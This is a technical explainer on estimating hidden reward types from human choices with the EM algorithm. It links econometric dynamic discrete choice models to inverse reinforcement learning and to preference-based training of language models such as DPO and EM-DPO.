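# Recovering hidden reward types from human choices with the EM algorithm, and the bias of a single pooled reward

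## Inferring rewards from choices when people differ

Economists and AI researchers both use people's choices to infer what those people want. Both assume that a person acts to collect as much reward as possible, where reward is a number that measures how much the person values an outcome, and both look for the reward that best accounts for a record of choices. Economists mostly use the reward to predict how people would respond to a tax or a pension rule that no government has tried. AI researchers mostly use it as a target for training, since for many tasks nobody can write down a suitable reward by hand. The two fields worked separately for years, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces how they arrived at nearly the same mathematics.

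People differ, and the record of their choices may not show how. Suppose Ruth and Daniel drive from the same street to the same office, and every morning each picks either a toll road or a slower free road. Ruth cares about her time and takes the toll road on 88 mornings in 100. Daniel would rather save the money and takes it on 12. An analyst who sees the trips but not the names finds that half of them used the toll road. The single reward that best fits this record makes the two roads equally attractive, as if the driver had no preference, but Ruth and Daniel each have a strong one.

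### A model of choice over time

Both fields model choice over time as a Markov decision process. At each step a person is in a state $s$, which includes everything relevant to the decision, such as the traffic or whether she owns a toll pass, and she takes one of a few actions $a$. The action brings an immediate reward $r(s,a)$ and leads to a next state $s'$ with probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$, which depends only on the current state and action. She chooses actions to maximise the expected sum of rewards, discounted at each step by a factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1. With $\beta=0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now.

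This model fails on almost any real data. One action in each state will usually be best and the person will always take it, so a single morning on the free road gives Ruth's record a probability of zero. Economists therefore assume that she knows something the analyst does not. Each action carries a taste shock $\varepsilon(a)$, such as a phone call she wants to finish on the slow road, and she takes the action with the largest total value, including the shock. The result is a dynamic discrete choice model. *Dynamic Discrete Choice Structural Models* (Aguirregabiria and Mira, 2007) starts from a version in which the shock is added to the reward, is drawn independently for every person and period, and affects the next state only through the action. The shocks also follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that gives exact formulas for the probability that a given action is best and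 for the average value of whichever action is best.

Write $Q(s,a)$ for the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing well afterwards, leaving out today's shock. The chance of coming out on top is then the softmax choice rule,

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s,a')},$$

and the values solve the soft Bellman equation,

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s,a').$$

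Here $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the choice probability, the probability that the person takes action $a$ in state $s$. The sums run over all available actions $a'$ and all possible next states $s'$. Ruth takes the toll road with probability 88% because its $Q$ is 2 higher for her than the alternative's, and Daniel takes it with probability 12% because its $Q$ is 2 lower for him. $V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$ before the day's shocks arrive. An ordinary Bellman equation would use the largest $Q$ instead of the log-sum. The log-sum is always at least that large, because the person sees the shocks before choosing and can benefit by responding to them. For example, when there are two actions and both have $Q = 0$, $V$ is $\log 2$, about 0.69.

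Although $Q$ and $V$ are defined in terms of each other, the equations have exactly one solution because each pass through them multiplies any error by at most $\beta$. To estimate the reward, an analyst tries a candidate $r$, solves for $Q$, computes how probable the recorded choices are under $\pi$, and adjusts $r$ to raise that probability. A method that ignored future rewards could misestimate $r$. For example, a student who pays tuition for years may get little reward from school itself, but such a method would attribute the choice to enjoyment of school rather than to the later wage.

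The formulas rely on two conventions. Making the shocks larger has the same effect on behaviour as making the rewards smaller, so analysts fix the scale of the shocks at one and measure rewards in that unit. The softmax rule depends only on differences in $Q$ between actions, so many different rewards lead to the same choices. Economists therefore often assume that they know the reward of one anchor action in each state.

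### Taste shocks or entropy

Machine learning researchers reached these equations through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations of a task. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled the routes of imperfect drivers from noisy data. Many patterns of behaviour fit the same observed averages, such as miles of motorway per trip, so they chose the pattern with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one that still matches those averages. This first version also counted the randomness of the environment as entropy, which favours risky actions when outcomes are uncertain. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, gave a version that counts only the randomness of the choices, and this is the one that matches the econometric model.

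The proof of the match is short. Maximising entropy in this way amounts to giving the decision maker a bonus for unpredictability. In each state, the person picks probabilities $q_a$ for the actions so as to maximise

$$\sum_a q_a\,Q(s,a)-\sum_a q_a\log q_a ,$$

where the second term is the entropy. Setting the derivative to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to one, makes $\log q_a$ equal to $Q(s,a)$ plus a constant, which is the softmax rule. Putting that rule back into the objective gives $\log\sum_a\exp Q(s,a)$, the same $V(s)$ as before. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, carries out both derivations side by side. With shocks of mean zero and unit scale, and an entropy bonus of weight one, the two models share one value function, one set of choice probabilities and one distribution over histories. No record of states and actions, however long, can tell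 them apart.

The readings still mean different things. To an economist, Ruth's choices are never random. On the mornings she took the free road, she had a reason that the analyst could not see, and following it made her better off. On the entropy reading, she randomizes because randomizing itself has value for her, an idea that Rawat and Rust find hard to motivate for people. Some researchers in inverse reinforcement learning treat the same deviations as mistakes. The choice of reading matters when calculating welfare, because a shock that Ruth enjoys counts toward the total and a mistake does not. None of the readings explains lasting differences between people well, because the randomness is new at every choice. It can explain why Ruth changes roads from one day to the next, but hardly why she and Daniel keep opposite habits all year.

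### Comparisons and reward models

Set the discount factor to zero and the future drops out: $Q(s,a)$ is just $r(s,a)$, and the softmax rule becomes the multinomial logit model of a one-off choice, as van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, note. Cut the options down to two and what remains is the Bradley–Terry model,

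$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\frac{\exp r(y_1)}{\exp r(y_1)+\exp r(y_2)}=\sigma\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

in which the logistic function $\sigma$ turns a difference in reward into the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive it directly from Gumbel shocks. They also show that with only two actions, fitting a reward to comparisons is a special case of inverse reinforcement learning.

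This small model carries most of reward learning for AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, a neural network learns to score outputs so that the preferred ones score higher, and a second round of training pushes the AI system towards high scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had contractors compare clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. They fitted a reward function to all the answers together, allowing for a 10% chance that a person answers at random. For chatbots the reward model is usually itself a language model, with a final layer that puts out a single score, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the Bradley–Terry version as the canonical one. Training minimises

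$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response that the person preferred, $y_l$ the other one, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the data. Nothing in the formula records who made the comparison.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, leaves out the separate reward model. The second round of training normally penalises the language model for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For any reward $r$, the best language model under that penalty is a softmax once more, proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. Read backwards, this equation expresses the reward through the language model:

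$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\kappa\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\kappa\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)} .$$

The normalising constant, which can't be computed in practice because it sums over all possible responses, cancels in the difference. Rafailov and colleagues put the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Zeng and colleagues point out that DPO and the two-stage method can produce different language models when the comparisons cover few of the possible responses. Both methods assume that everyone has the same reward.

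### Types and finite mixtures

The simplest way to let people differ is to suppose that they fall into a few groups. A type is a hidden group of people who share one reward function, and each person belongs to one type. The type share $w_k$ is the fraction of the population that belongs to type $k$. With $K$ types, the probability of everything person $i$ did is

$$L_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\prod_{t}\pi_k(a_{it}\mid s_{it}),$$

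where $a_{it}$ and $s_{it}$ are the person's action and state in period $t$, and $\pi_k$ comes from the softmax rule with type $k$'s reward. This is a finite mixture: a model in which the data come from a fixed number of types in unknown shares. Aguirregabiria and Mira write it in a fuller form, which also multiplies in the probabilities of state changes and of recorded payoffs such as wages. Every type needs its own solution of the Bellman equation for every candidate reward, and that cost is the main reason why economists work with a handful of types instead of a continuous range.

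The sum over types goes outside the product over choices because each person keeps one type for the whole history. If the sum were inside, a driver could have Ruth's type on Monday and Daniel's on Tuesday, and the formula would reduce to a single set of averaged choice probabilities. Because the type is fixed, repeated choices count as evidence about it. The type probability is the probability that a driver is of Ruth's type given that driver's choices. If half the drivers are like Ruth and half like Daniel, this probability is 88% after one trip on the toll road and above 99% after three toll trips out of three. The analyst starts without knowing the rewards or the shares, so the EM algorithm alternates between computing type probabilities and re-estimating the rewards and shares with those probabilities as weights.

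### What the record has to contain

How much a data set reveals about types depends on which choices the analyst can trace to the same person. The least informative data have one answer per person or, equivalently, many answers per person with the names removed. In the commuting example, such data show only that drivers take the toll road on half the trips, which fits two opposed types exactly as well as it fits a population of indifferent drivers. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves a more general limit for preference comparisons. The result covers M-estimators, which minimise a loss averaged over data points and include most methods in practical use. From anonymous answers, no M-estimator can reliably learn even how much the reward difference between two responses varies from person to person, however many answers there are.

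Several answers from each person can reveal whether people differ, provided the answers can be linked. Suppose we observe each driver on two mornings. A driver's two choices agree half the time if everyone is indifferent, but 79% of the time if half the drivers are like Ruth and half are like Daniel. The toll road's overall share is one half in both cases. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* uses the same fact to show that pairs of comparisons by the same person are enough to avoid its impossibility result, because a model can learn from them how often particular answers occur together.

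Economists usually have sequences in which a choice changes the next state. For example, a driver who buys a toll pass today faces a different decision tomorrow. Such data typically follow many people over few periods, and they hold more information than separate answers because they also show what people give up now for later benefits. But a steady habit in these data can have more than one explanation. In an example from Aguirregabiria and Mira, workers may stay in one occupation because they dislike switching or because they have lasting skills that suit the job. An analyst who leaves out the lasting differences will misestimate how much workers dislike switching. The analyst also has to let the type shares depend on the state in which each history begins, since drivers who already own a pass on the first recorded day are probably mostly of Ruth's type.

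Can an analyst recover the types, and what goes wrong if the analyst ignores them? The first question now arises outside economics too. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes extensions of DPO that use EM-style procedures to infer hidden types and train a policy for each type at the same time. The rewards in that setting may be large neural networks with parts that all types share, and it is not obvious that methods built for small economic models will work there.

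Ignoring the types by fitting one pooled reward to all trips can give wrong predictions. Suppose a toll cut makes the toll road more attractive to every driver by half a unit of reward. The pooled reward predicts that the road's share will rise from 50% to 62%. With Ruth's and Daniel's true rewards, it rises to 55%, because most drivers already have a firm preference. In other cases, no single reward can reproduce the pooled choices. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three people who each rank three answers quite consistently. Two people prefer the first answer to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. A Bradley–Terry reward that matched those majorities would have to score the first answer above itself, which is impossible.

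## The EM algorithm for hidden types in dynamic choice models

The usual way to estimate the rewards and shares of hidden types is maximum likelihood, which looks for the values that make the recorded histories most probable. For $N$ people, the quantity to maximise is the sum of the logarithms of their mixture probabilities $L_i$,

$$\ell(\theta,w)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_k(a_{it}\mid s_{it};\theta_k)\Big],$$

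where $\theta_k$ stands for the parameters of type $k$'s reward.

With a single type, the logarithm turns the product over time into a sum with one term per choice. The analyst can then work in stages, for instance by estimating how the state changes from month to month and then estimating the rewards. With several types, the logarithm contains a sum over types, so the terms no longer separate. Changing one type's reward improves the fit by an amount that depends on how well the other types already explain the same history, so the analyst has to search over all the rewards and shares at once. Barkley warns in *Dynamic Structural Econometrics*, a teaching notebook with working code, that direct maximisation performs poorly in practice. It can be slow, and the answer may depend heavily on where the search starts.

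### Type probabilities as weights

Differentiating the log-likelihood suggests an easier way. Llull, in *Conditional Choice Probability (CCP) estimation*, a set of lecture notes, shows that at the maximum the parameters satisfy

$$0=\sum_{i}\rho_{ik}\sum_{t}\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_k}\log\pi_k(a_{it}\mid s_{it};\theta_k),\qquad
\rho_{ik}=\frac{w_k\prod_t\pi_k(a_{it}\mid s_{it};\theta_k)}{\sum_{j}w_j\prod_t\pi_j(a_{it}\mid s_{it};\theta_j)} .$$

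By Bayes' rule, $\rho_{ik}$ is person $i$'s type probability for type $k$. If the type probabilities were fixed, the equation on the left would describe an ordinary one-type fit in which each person has weight $\rho_{ik}$. But they depend on the rewards and shares, so the EM algorithm computes them in the E-step and holds them fixed during the M-step. Dempster, Laird and Rubin described the algorithm in general form in 1977.

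The standard example in this literature is a 1987 study by the economist John Rust of a man who decided when to replace the engines of a fleet of buses. Suppose that there are many such managers, each with one bus, and two equally common types. Leave mileage aside for now and let the first type replace the engine with probability 0.8 in any period and the second type with probability 0.3. We observe one manager who replaces, replaces and then keeps. The first type does this with probability $0.8\times0.8\times0.2=0.128$ and the second with probability $0.3\times0.3\times0.7=0.063$. The equal shares cancel, and the probability that the manager belongs to the first type is

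$$\frac{0.128}{0.128+0.063}\approx 0.67 .$$

If only a fifth of managers belonged to the first type, the same three choices would give 0.34. The probabilities of state changes also cancel if they are the same for both types. If one type's engines wore out faster, the analyst would have to multiply each type's choice probabilities by its probabilities of state changes.

The M-step first sets each type's share to the average of its type probabilities, $w_k=\frac1N\sum_i\rho_{ik}$. A second manager who keeps the engine all three times belongs to the first type with probability 0.02. If these two managers are the whole data set, the first type's share falls from 0.50 to 0.35. The M-step then re-estimates the first type's replacement rate as a weighted frequency, in which each of the first manager's choices has weight 0.67 and each of the second manager's has weight 0.02. This rate falls from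 0.80 to 0.64, and the other type's rate falls from 0.30 to 0.17. The probability of the whole data set rises from 0.017 to 0.026. In a real application, the M-step fits the parameters of a reward instead of a replacement rate, but it uses the weights in the same way.

The likelihood can never fall during such a round. Write $L_{ik}$ for the probability of person $i$'s history under type $k$. For any positive weights $\rho_{ik}$ that add up to one for each person,

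$$\log\sum_k w_kL_{ik}\;\ge\;\sum_k\rho_{ik}\log\frac{w_kL_{ik}}{\rho_{ik}},$$

and the two sides are equal when the weights are the type probabilities. The E-step makes the two sides equal at the current estimates. The M-step then raises the right-hand side, summed over people, and the left-hand side has to rise by at least as much. This guarantees improvement but not the best answer, since the algorithm can still settle on a poor local peak.

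Assigning each manager to the more probable type and fitting each group separately would exaggerate the difference between the types. Suppose we have unlimited managers, with three choices from each, and start from the true replacement rates of 0.8 and 0.3. Managers with two or three replacements would go into one group and the rest into the other, and the groups' replacement rates would be 0.83 and 0.20. With fractional weights, the estimates would stay at the true rates. Fractional weights also suit short histories, from which we can learn a good deal about the population but often little about any one person.

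When the recording starts partway through people's histories, the type shares must depend on the first recorded state, as with the drivers who already own a toll pass. Llull's version of the share update gives each starting state its own shares and averages the type probabilities only over people first recorded in that state.

### What the M-step costs

The most direct version of the M-step solves the soft Bellman equation for each type at every trial reward. Each pass over the states may shrink the error only by the factor $\beta$. At $\beta=0.99$, a plausible value for monthly data, making the error a million times smaller can take nearly 1,400 passes. With three types, 100 trial rewards for each type per M-step, and 50 rounds, EM would solve the equation 15,000 times.

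Arcidiacono and Jones reduce this computation in *Finite Mixture Distribution, Sequential Likelihood, and the EM Algorithm* (working paper 2000, journal version 2003). Once the type probabilities are fixed, the objective is again a sum of logarithms, with separate terms for choices, state changes and outcomes such as wages. The M-step can therefore fit the state changes and wages first, using the type probabilities as weights, then hold those estimates fixed and fit the rewards. Each trial reward still requires solving the Bellman equation, but the search covers far fewer parameters at a time.

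The staged fit discards the evidence that choices hold about state changes, which a joint fit would use. For example, a manager who replaces engines early may expect them to wear out fast. The staged estimates still approach the truth as the data grow, but with somewhat larger errors. Arcidiacono and Jones report large savings in computation and little loss of efficiency compared with full maximum likelihood.

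### Reading future values off choices

The larger saving comes from not solving the Bellman equation at all during the search. People have already worked out what their futures are worth to them, and their choices reflect it. Taking logarithms of the softmax rule gives

$$V(s)=Q(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)\qquad\text{for any action }a.$$

The value of being in a state equals the value of any one action there plus a correction that depends only on how often people take that action. The correction is larger for rare actions because, as Llull explains, someone who takes an unlikely action must have had a strong unobserved reason for it. For Ruth, who takes the toll road with probability 88%, the correction is 0.13 for the toll road and 2.13 for the free road. These corrections differ by 2, which is also the gap between the values of the roads, so both roads give the same $V$. The economists Joseph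 Hotz and Robert Miller proved in 1993 that choice probabilities determine the differences in value between actions under much more general distributions of the shocks. Economists call the step from probabilities to values the Hotz–Miller inversion.

The inversion replaces one unknown, $V$, with another, $Q$. In some problems the remaining unknown then cancels. Engine replacement is the classic case, because a new engine makes the old mileage irrelevant. Let $x$ be the mileage, reset to 0 by a replacement, and let the reward $r(\text{replace})$ be the same at any mileage. Replacing then has the same value $Q$ in every state. Write tomorrow's value in every state in terms of replacing tomorrow, and this common value drops out of the comparison between keeping and replacing today:

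$$Q(x,\text{keep})-Q(x,\text{replace})=r(x,\text{keep})-r(\text{replace})+\beta\Big[\log\pi(\text{replace}\mid 0)-\sum_{x'}p(x'\mid x,\text{keep})\log\pi(\text{replace}\mid x')\Big].$$

The bracket contains only next-period choice probabilities and the probabilities of reaching each mileage, and an analyst can estimate both from the data before trying any reward. Suppose managers replace 5% of engines at zero mileage and 20% at the mileage this bus will reach next month. The bracket is then $\log(0.05/0.20)=-1.39$, and with $\beta=0.9$ keeping the old engine reduces future value by 1.25 units. The analyst then only has to estimate an ordinary logit model with a known number added to it.

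Economists call an action like replacement, which wipes out the effect of earlier choices, a renewal action. Arcidiacono and Miller (2007), in *CCP Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity*, treat it as the simplest case of finite dependence: two different choices today, followed by suitable choices over the next few periods, lead to the same distribution of states. Llull gives an example with work experience. A woman who works this year and stays home the next ends up with as much experience as one who stays home first and works afterwards. Everything from the third year on cancels, and with $x$ now standing for years of experience,

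$$\begin{aligned}Q(x,\text{work})-Q(x,\text{home})={}&r(x,\text{work})-r(x,\text{home})\\&+\beta\big[r(x{+}1,\text{home})-r(x,\text{work})-\log\pi(\text{home}\mid x{+}1)+\log\pi(\text{work}\mid x)\big].\end{aligned}$$

The paths in this comparison only have to reach the same state, even if no one would want to follow them. If the reward also depends on whether she worked last year, the comparison has to run for one more period. Arcidiacono and Miller work through this case.

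When no such paths exist, the choice probabilities still simplify the problem. Averaging the inversion formula over actions gives

$$V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\big[r(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]+\beta\sum_{s'}p^{\pi}(s'\mid s)\,V(s'),$$

where $p^{\pi}(s'\mid s)$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ for someone who behaves according to $\pi$. With $\pi$ fixed, this is a set of linear equations in $V$, much easier to solve than the Bellman equation with its log-sum. For very large or continuous state spaces, Adusumilli and Eckardt (2019), in *Temporal-Difference Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, borrow a method from reinforcement learning. They approximate the value terms by weighted sums of chosen functions of state and action, and find the weights from observed pairs of successive states and actions. Their method doesn't need a model of how states change, and they combine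 it with EM for hidden types.

These shortcuts are less precise than full solution because the estimated choice probabilities contain sampling error, which carries over into the estimated rewards. Llull reports a replication exercise on the engine problem without hidden types. With 25,000 observations, the shortcut reduced computing time from 1,070 seconds to 133 but raised the standard error of the mileage cost from 0.02 to 0.41.

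### Arcidiacono and Miller's loop

The inversion needs each type's choice probabilities separately, but an analyst who doesn't know who belongs to which type can't count how often each type replaces its engines. Arcidiacono and Miller (2011), in *Conditional Choice Probability Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models With Unobserved Heterogeneity*, solved this by also updating the choice probabilities inside the EM loop. Their 2007 version starts from guesses for the rewards, the shares and each type's choice probabilities, and repeats four steps.

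1. Compute every person's type probabilities from the current guesses. The future-value terms come from the current choice probabilities, so there is no Bellman equation to solve.
2. Average the type probabilities to get the new shares.
3. Re-estimate the rewards by a weighted fit, again with the future-value terms held fixed.
4. Update each type's choice probabilities.

The last step can use the model or the data. The model-based update puts the new rewards and the old choice probabilities into the softmax rule and takes whatever probabilities come out. The data-based update counts how often people take each action in each state, weighting everyone by their type probability:

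$$\hat\pi_k(a\mid s)=\frac{\sum_i\sum_t\rho_{ik}\,\mathbf 1\{a_{it}=a,\;s_{it}=s\}}{\sum_i\sum_t\rho_{ik}\,\mathbf 1\{s_{it}=s\}},$$

where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The two-manager example above was a calculation of this kind with a single state.

Each update suits different data. Model-based probabilities are available even in states that nobody in the sample visited, but a mistake in the reward model carries over into them. Weighted frequencies depend on the reward formula only through the type probabilities, but they are noisy in rarely visited states. Barkley's code keeps every estimated probability between 0.0001 and 0.9999, because the logarithm of zero would break the next round. *Supplement to “Conditional Choice Probability Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models”* (Arcidiacono and Miller, 2011) describes simulations in which a flexible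 logit model replaces the raw counts and smooths across neighbouring states. When the type is hidden, Arcidiacono and Miller refit the logit model in every round with the new type probabilities as weights.

The starting guesses must differ between types. If both types began with the same rewards and choice probabilities, every type probability would equal the type's share, so both types would get the same update and never separate. Arcidiacono and Miller suggest fitting the model without hidden types and then perturbing the result.

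Plain EM never lowers the likelihood, but that guarantee doesn't cover a whole round of this loop, because updating the choice probabilities changes the function that the M-step maximises. Arcidiacono and Miller prove for both updates that, if the data are sufficient to identify the types, the highest-likelihood point among those where the loop can settle approaches the true rewards and shares as the number of people grows. An analyst who runs the loop once and accepts the first such point doesn't have that assurance. The loop may also settle slowly. In their simulations, Arcidiacono and Miller compared likelihoods 25 rounds apart and stopped only when the difference was below $10^{-7}$ twice in a row.

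Arcidiacono and Miller's method also covers hidden states that change. A driver with Daniel's tastes may come to value time more after having a child, and demand in a local market may be high for some years and then drop. The method lets the hidden state follow a Markov chain, which moves from state $j$ to state $k$ with a fixed probability each period. Permanent types are the special case in which the state never changes. The likelihood sums over every possible path of hidden states, and with two states and 30 periods there are more than a billion paths. Carrying the probabilities forward one period at a time gives the same total in 30 small matrix multiplications. The E-step computes a probability for each hidden state in each period. The M-step then estimates the probability of moving from $j$ to $k$ as the expected number of such moves divided by the expected number of periods spent in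 $j$, excluding the last period.

A two-stage variant estimates the rewards after the EM loop instead of inside it. It requires data on some outcome that depends on the hidden type, such as wages or the price in a market. In the first stage, the E-step multiplies the probability of the observed outcomes by the type-weighted choice frequencies, which it uses in place of the reward model. The loop yields the type shares, the outcome model and each type's choice probabilities without any assumptions about rewards. In the second stage, the analyst estimates the rewards from those choice probabilities by any available method, including simulation of future paths when finite dependence fails. The outcomes must be informative enough to reveal the types, and errors from the first stage carry over into the second.

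### Truncating the inner solver

Without finite dependence, each round of the loop has to solve a set of linear equations for $V$ for every type. Solving them exactly in the early rounds is largely wasted, because the choice probabilities in the equations change in the next round. Chen, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026), in *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity*, therefore run the solver for only $q$ steps per round, starting from the previous round's solution. They keep the E-step and the share update of earlier EM estimators. They use the unfinished solution in the M-step, and then update the choice probabilities from the model. With only one type, the E-step is unnecessary, and the method reduces to a sequential estimator that Aguirregabiria and Mira developed for models without hidden types.

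The gain is greatest when the reward is linear in its parameters, $r_k(s,a)=\sum_m\theta_{km}\phi_m(s,a)$, where the $\phi_m$ are known features such as mileage or the cost of a replacement. The value function then splits up in the same way,

$$V_k(s)=\sum_m\theta_{km}W_{km}(s)+W_{k0}(s).$$

Here $W_{km}(s)$ is the discounted total of feature $m$ that a person of type $k$ can expect from state $s$ onwards, and $W_{k0}(s)$ collects the correction terms. None of the $W$ terms depends on $\theta$, so the analyst computes them once per round and then needs only a weighted sum to try another reward.

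For this class of rewards, Chen and colleagues prove that stopping the solver early does not change the estimate. When the loop has converged, $q$ further solver steps leave the solution unchanged, and under a mild condition on the solver this happens only if the solution is already exact. The possible fixed points are therefore the same for every $q$. The estimator is the fixed point with the highest likelihood, so it is also the same. The usual standard errors remain valid. The choice of $q$ affects only the running time and whether the loop converges. The theory covers convergence only from starting values close to the truth, where the truncated version converges if the version with an exact solver does and $q$ is large enough. Chen and colleagues recommend starting with a small $q$ and raising it only if the loop fails to converge.

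The method makes it practical to estimate models with more types. In an application to household purchases of cola, the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of types, and a model with ten types took 4.8 minutes on average. Chen and colleagues assume that the number of types is known and suggest choosing it by a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters. To deal with the first recorded state, they assume that each type has settled into its long-run pattern before the recording starts, which would be a poor assumption for people who have just entered the labour market. When the reward is not linear in its parameters, as with a neural network, the exact result no longer applies. Truncation then changes the precision of the estimates, but the change shrinks as the solver gets closer to the exact answer.

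### The same loop in inverse reinforcement learning

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning reached the same algorithm for demonstrations from several people with different aims. They usually speak of intentions instead of types. Babes and colleagues (2011) treated the task as clustering. According to *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021), they used EM to sort demonstrations into a number of clusters fixed in advance, while estimating a reward for each cluster by maximum likelihood. As in the engine example, the E-step multiplies the probabilities of the actions in a demonstration under each candidate reward, weights the products by the shares and normalises. Economists assign a type to each person, whereas these methods assign one to each demonstration, so two demonstrations by the same driver may end up in different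 clusters.

The M-step differs more. Bighashdel and colleagues use the maximum-entropy model and improve the rewards by gradient steps instead of a complete fit. For a demonstration $\tau$ with type probability $\rho_{\tau k}$, type $k$'s part of the gradient is

$$\rho_{\tau k}\sum_s\big(\mu_\tau(s)-\mathbb E_k[\mu(s)]\big)\,\frac{\partial r_k(s)}{\partial\psi},$$

where $\mu_\tau(s)$ counts the visits to state $s$ in the demonstration, $\mathbb E_k[\mu(s)]$ is the number of visits that type $k$'s current reward predicts, and $\psi$ is any parameter of the reward network. States that the demonstrator visits more often than predicted gain reward, and the others lose it. To predict the visits, the method has to solve the decision problem for every type, and it assumes that the analyst knows how the environment works. This is the cost that economists avoid with the Hotz–Miller inversion.

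Bighashdel and colleagues also remove the need to fix the number of types. They give each demonstration a prior probability of joining an existing type, proportional to the number of other demonstrations in that type, and a small prior probability of starting a new one. For example, with 20 demonstrations and the new-type parameter set to 1, a type that holds 12 of the other demonstrations gets a prior probability of 0.6, and a new type gets 0.05. The exact E-step is intractable because the number of possible types has no upper limit. One of their two algorithms computes the type probabilities for one demonstration at a time and draws a type at random from them. The other draws a type from the prior and accepts or rejects it according to how well it explains the demonstration. Random draws from the type probabilities reproduce the fractional weights on average, so they avoid the exaggeration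 that comes from always choosing the most probable type.

All types share a base network that turns the description of a state into a list of features, and each type has its own small network that turns those features into a reward. In the M-step, a type's own network learns only from demonstrations that probably belong to that type, while the base network learns from all of them. The reward for a rare type can therefore use features learned partly from the demonstrations of common types.

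Small economic models often share parameters across types too. In Barkley's version of the engine problem, the reward for keeping an engine is the sum of a constant, a cost per mile that is the same for both types, and a term for the bus's hidden type. The M-step is then a single logit fit in which every bus appears twice, once as each type, weighted by its type probabilities. Sharing a component doesn't change the E-step, but the M-step has to fit all types together. Chen and colleagues can fit the types one at a time because their types have no reward parameters in common.

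## EM for preference comparisons with a reward model shared across types

An annotator's record of comparisons is simpler than a manager's record of engine replacements. Each entry holds a prompt $x_{ij}$, the response $y^w_{ij}$ annotator $i$ preferred and the response $y^l_{ij}$ she rejected. Her answer to one comparison does not affect the next, so there is no Bellman equation to solve, and the probability of her whole record under type $k$ is a product of Bradley–Terry probabilities. The EM loop needs few changes. The main difficulty is that the reward model may be a neural network with billions of parameters, too many to learn separately for every type.

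### EM-DPO

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, combine the loop with DPO. Their algorithm, EM-DPO, trains a language model $\pi_k$ for each type, and this model stands in for the type's reward as in ordinary DPO. Type $k$ prefers $y^w$ to $y^l$ with probability

$$P_k(y^w\succ y^l\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\kappa\log\frac{\pi_k(y^w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w\mid x)}-\kappa\log\frac{\pi_k(y^l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l\mid x)}\Big).$$

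Write $P_{ijk}$ for this probability in annotator $i$'s $j$-th comparison. The E-step multiplies over everything that one annotator answered:

$$\rho_{ik}=\frac{w_k\prod_j P_{ijk}}{\sum_{\ell}w_\ell\prod_j P_{ij\ell}} .$$

The M-step sets each share to the average of its type probabilities and trains the language models to maximise

$$\sum_i\sum_k\rho_{ik}\sum_j\log P_{ijk}.$$

This is DPO with the type probabilities as weights. When annotators choose among three or more responses, a softmax over all of them replaces the logistic function, and the rest stays the same.

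The E-step leaves out the probability of the prompts because Chidambaram and colleagues assume that the prompts an annotator sees do not depend on the annotator's type. The probabilities therefore cancel, as the probabilities of state changes did for the engines. The assumption suits a study that assigns prompts at random, but it would fail for a public chatbot, where people write their own prompts and a programmer's questions may reveal as much about her type as her choices between responses.

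The constant $\kappa$ also affects how quickly answers shift the type probability. Suppose training has made each preferred response 20 times more likely relative to the rejected one under the first type's model, and has left the second type's model at the reference. With $\kappa=0.1$, ten such answers move the probability of the first type from 0.50 to 0.80. With $\kappa=1$, they move it to 0.998. Chidambaram and colleagues include $\kappa$ in their derivation but omit it from the E-step in their algorithm listing, which is equivalent to setting it to one there. Anyone who reimplements the method has to choose between the two versions.

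The algorithm begins with equal shares and $K$ copies of the same fine-tuned model. Identical copies would never separate, so Chidambaram and colleagues take the first assignment from K-means, a standard clustering algorithm. They acknowledge that the result is sensitive to this initial assignment. They ran five EM rounds in their experiments with a seven-billion-parameter model. A complete M-step isn't necessary, since any update that raises the weighted objective also raises the likelihood, but a short run of noisy gradient steps may not raise the weighted objective. Memory grows in proportion to the number of types, and computing time grows at least as fast.

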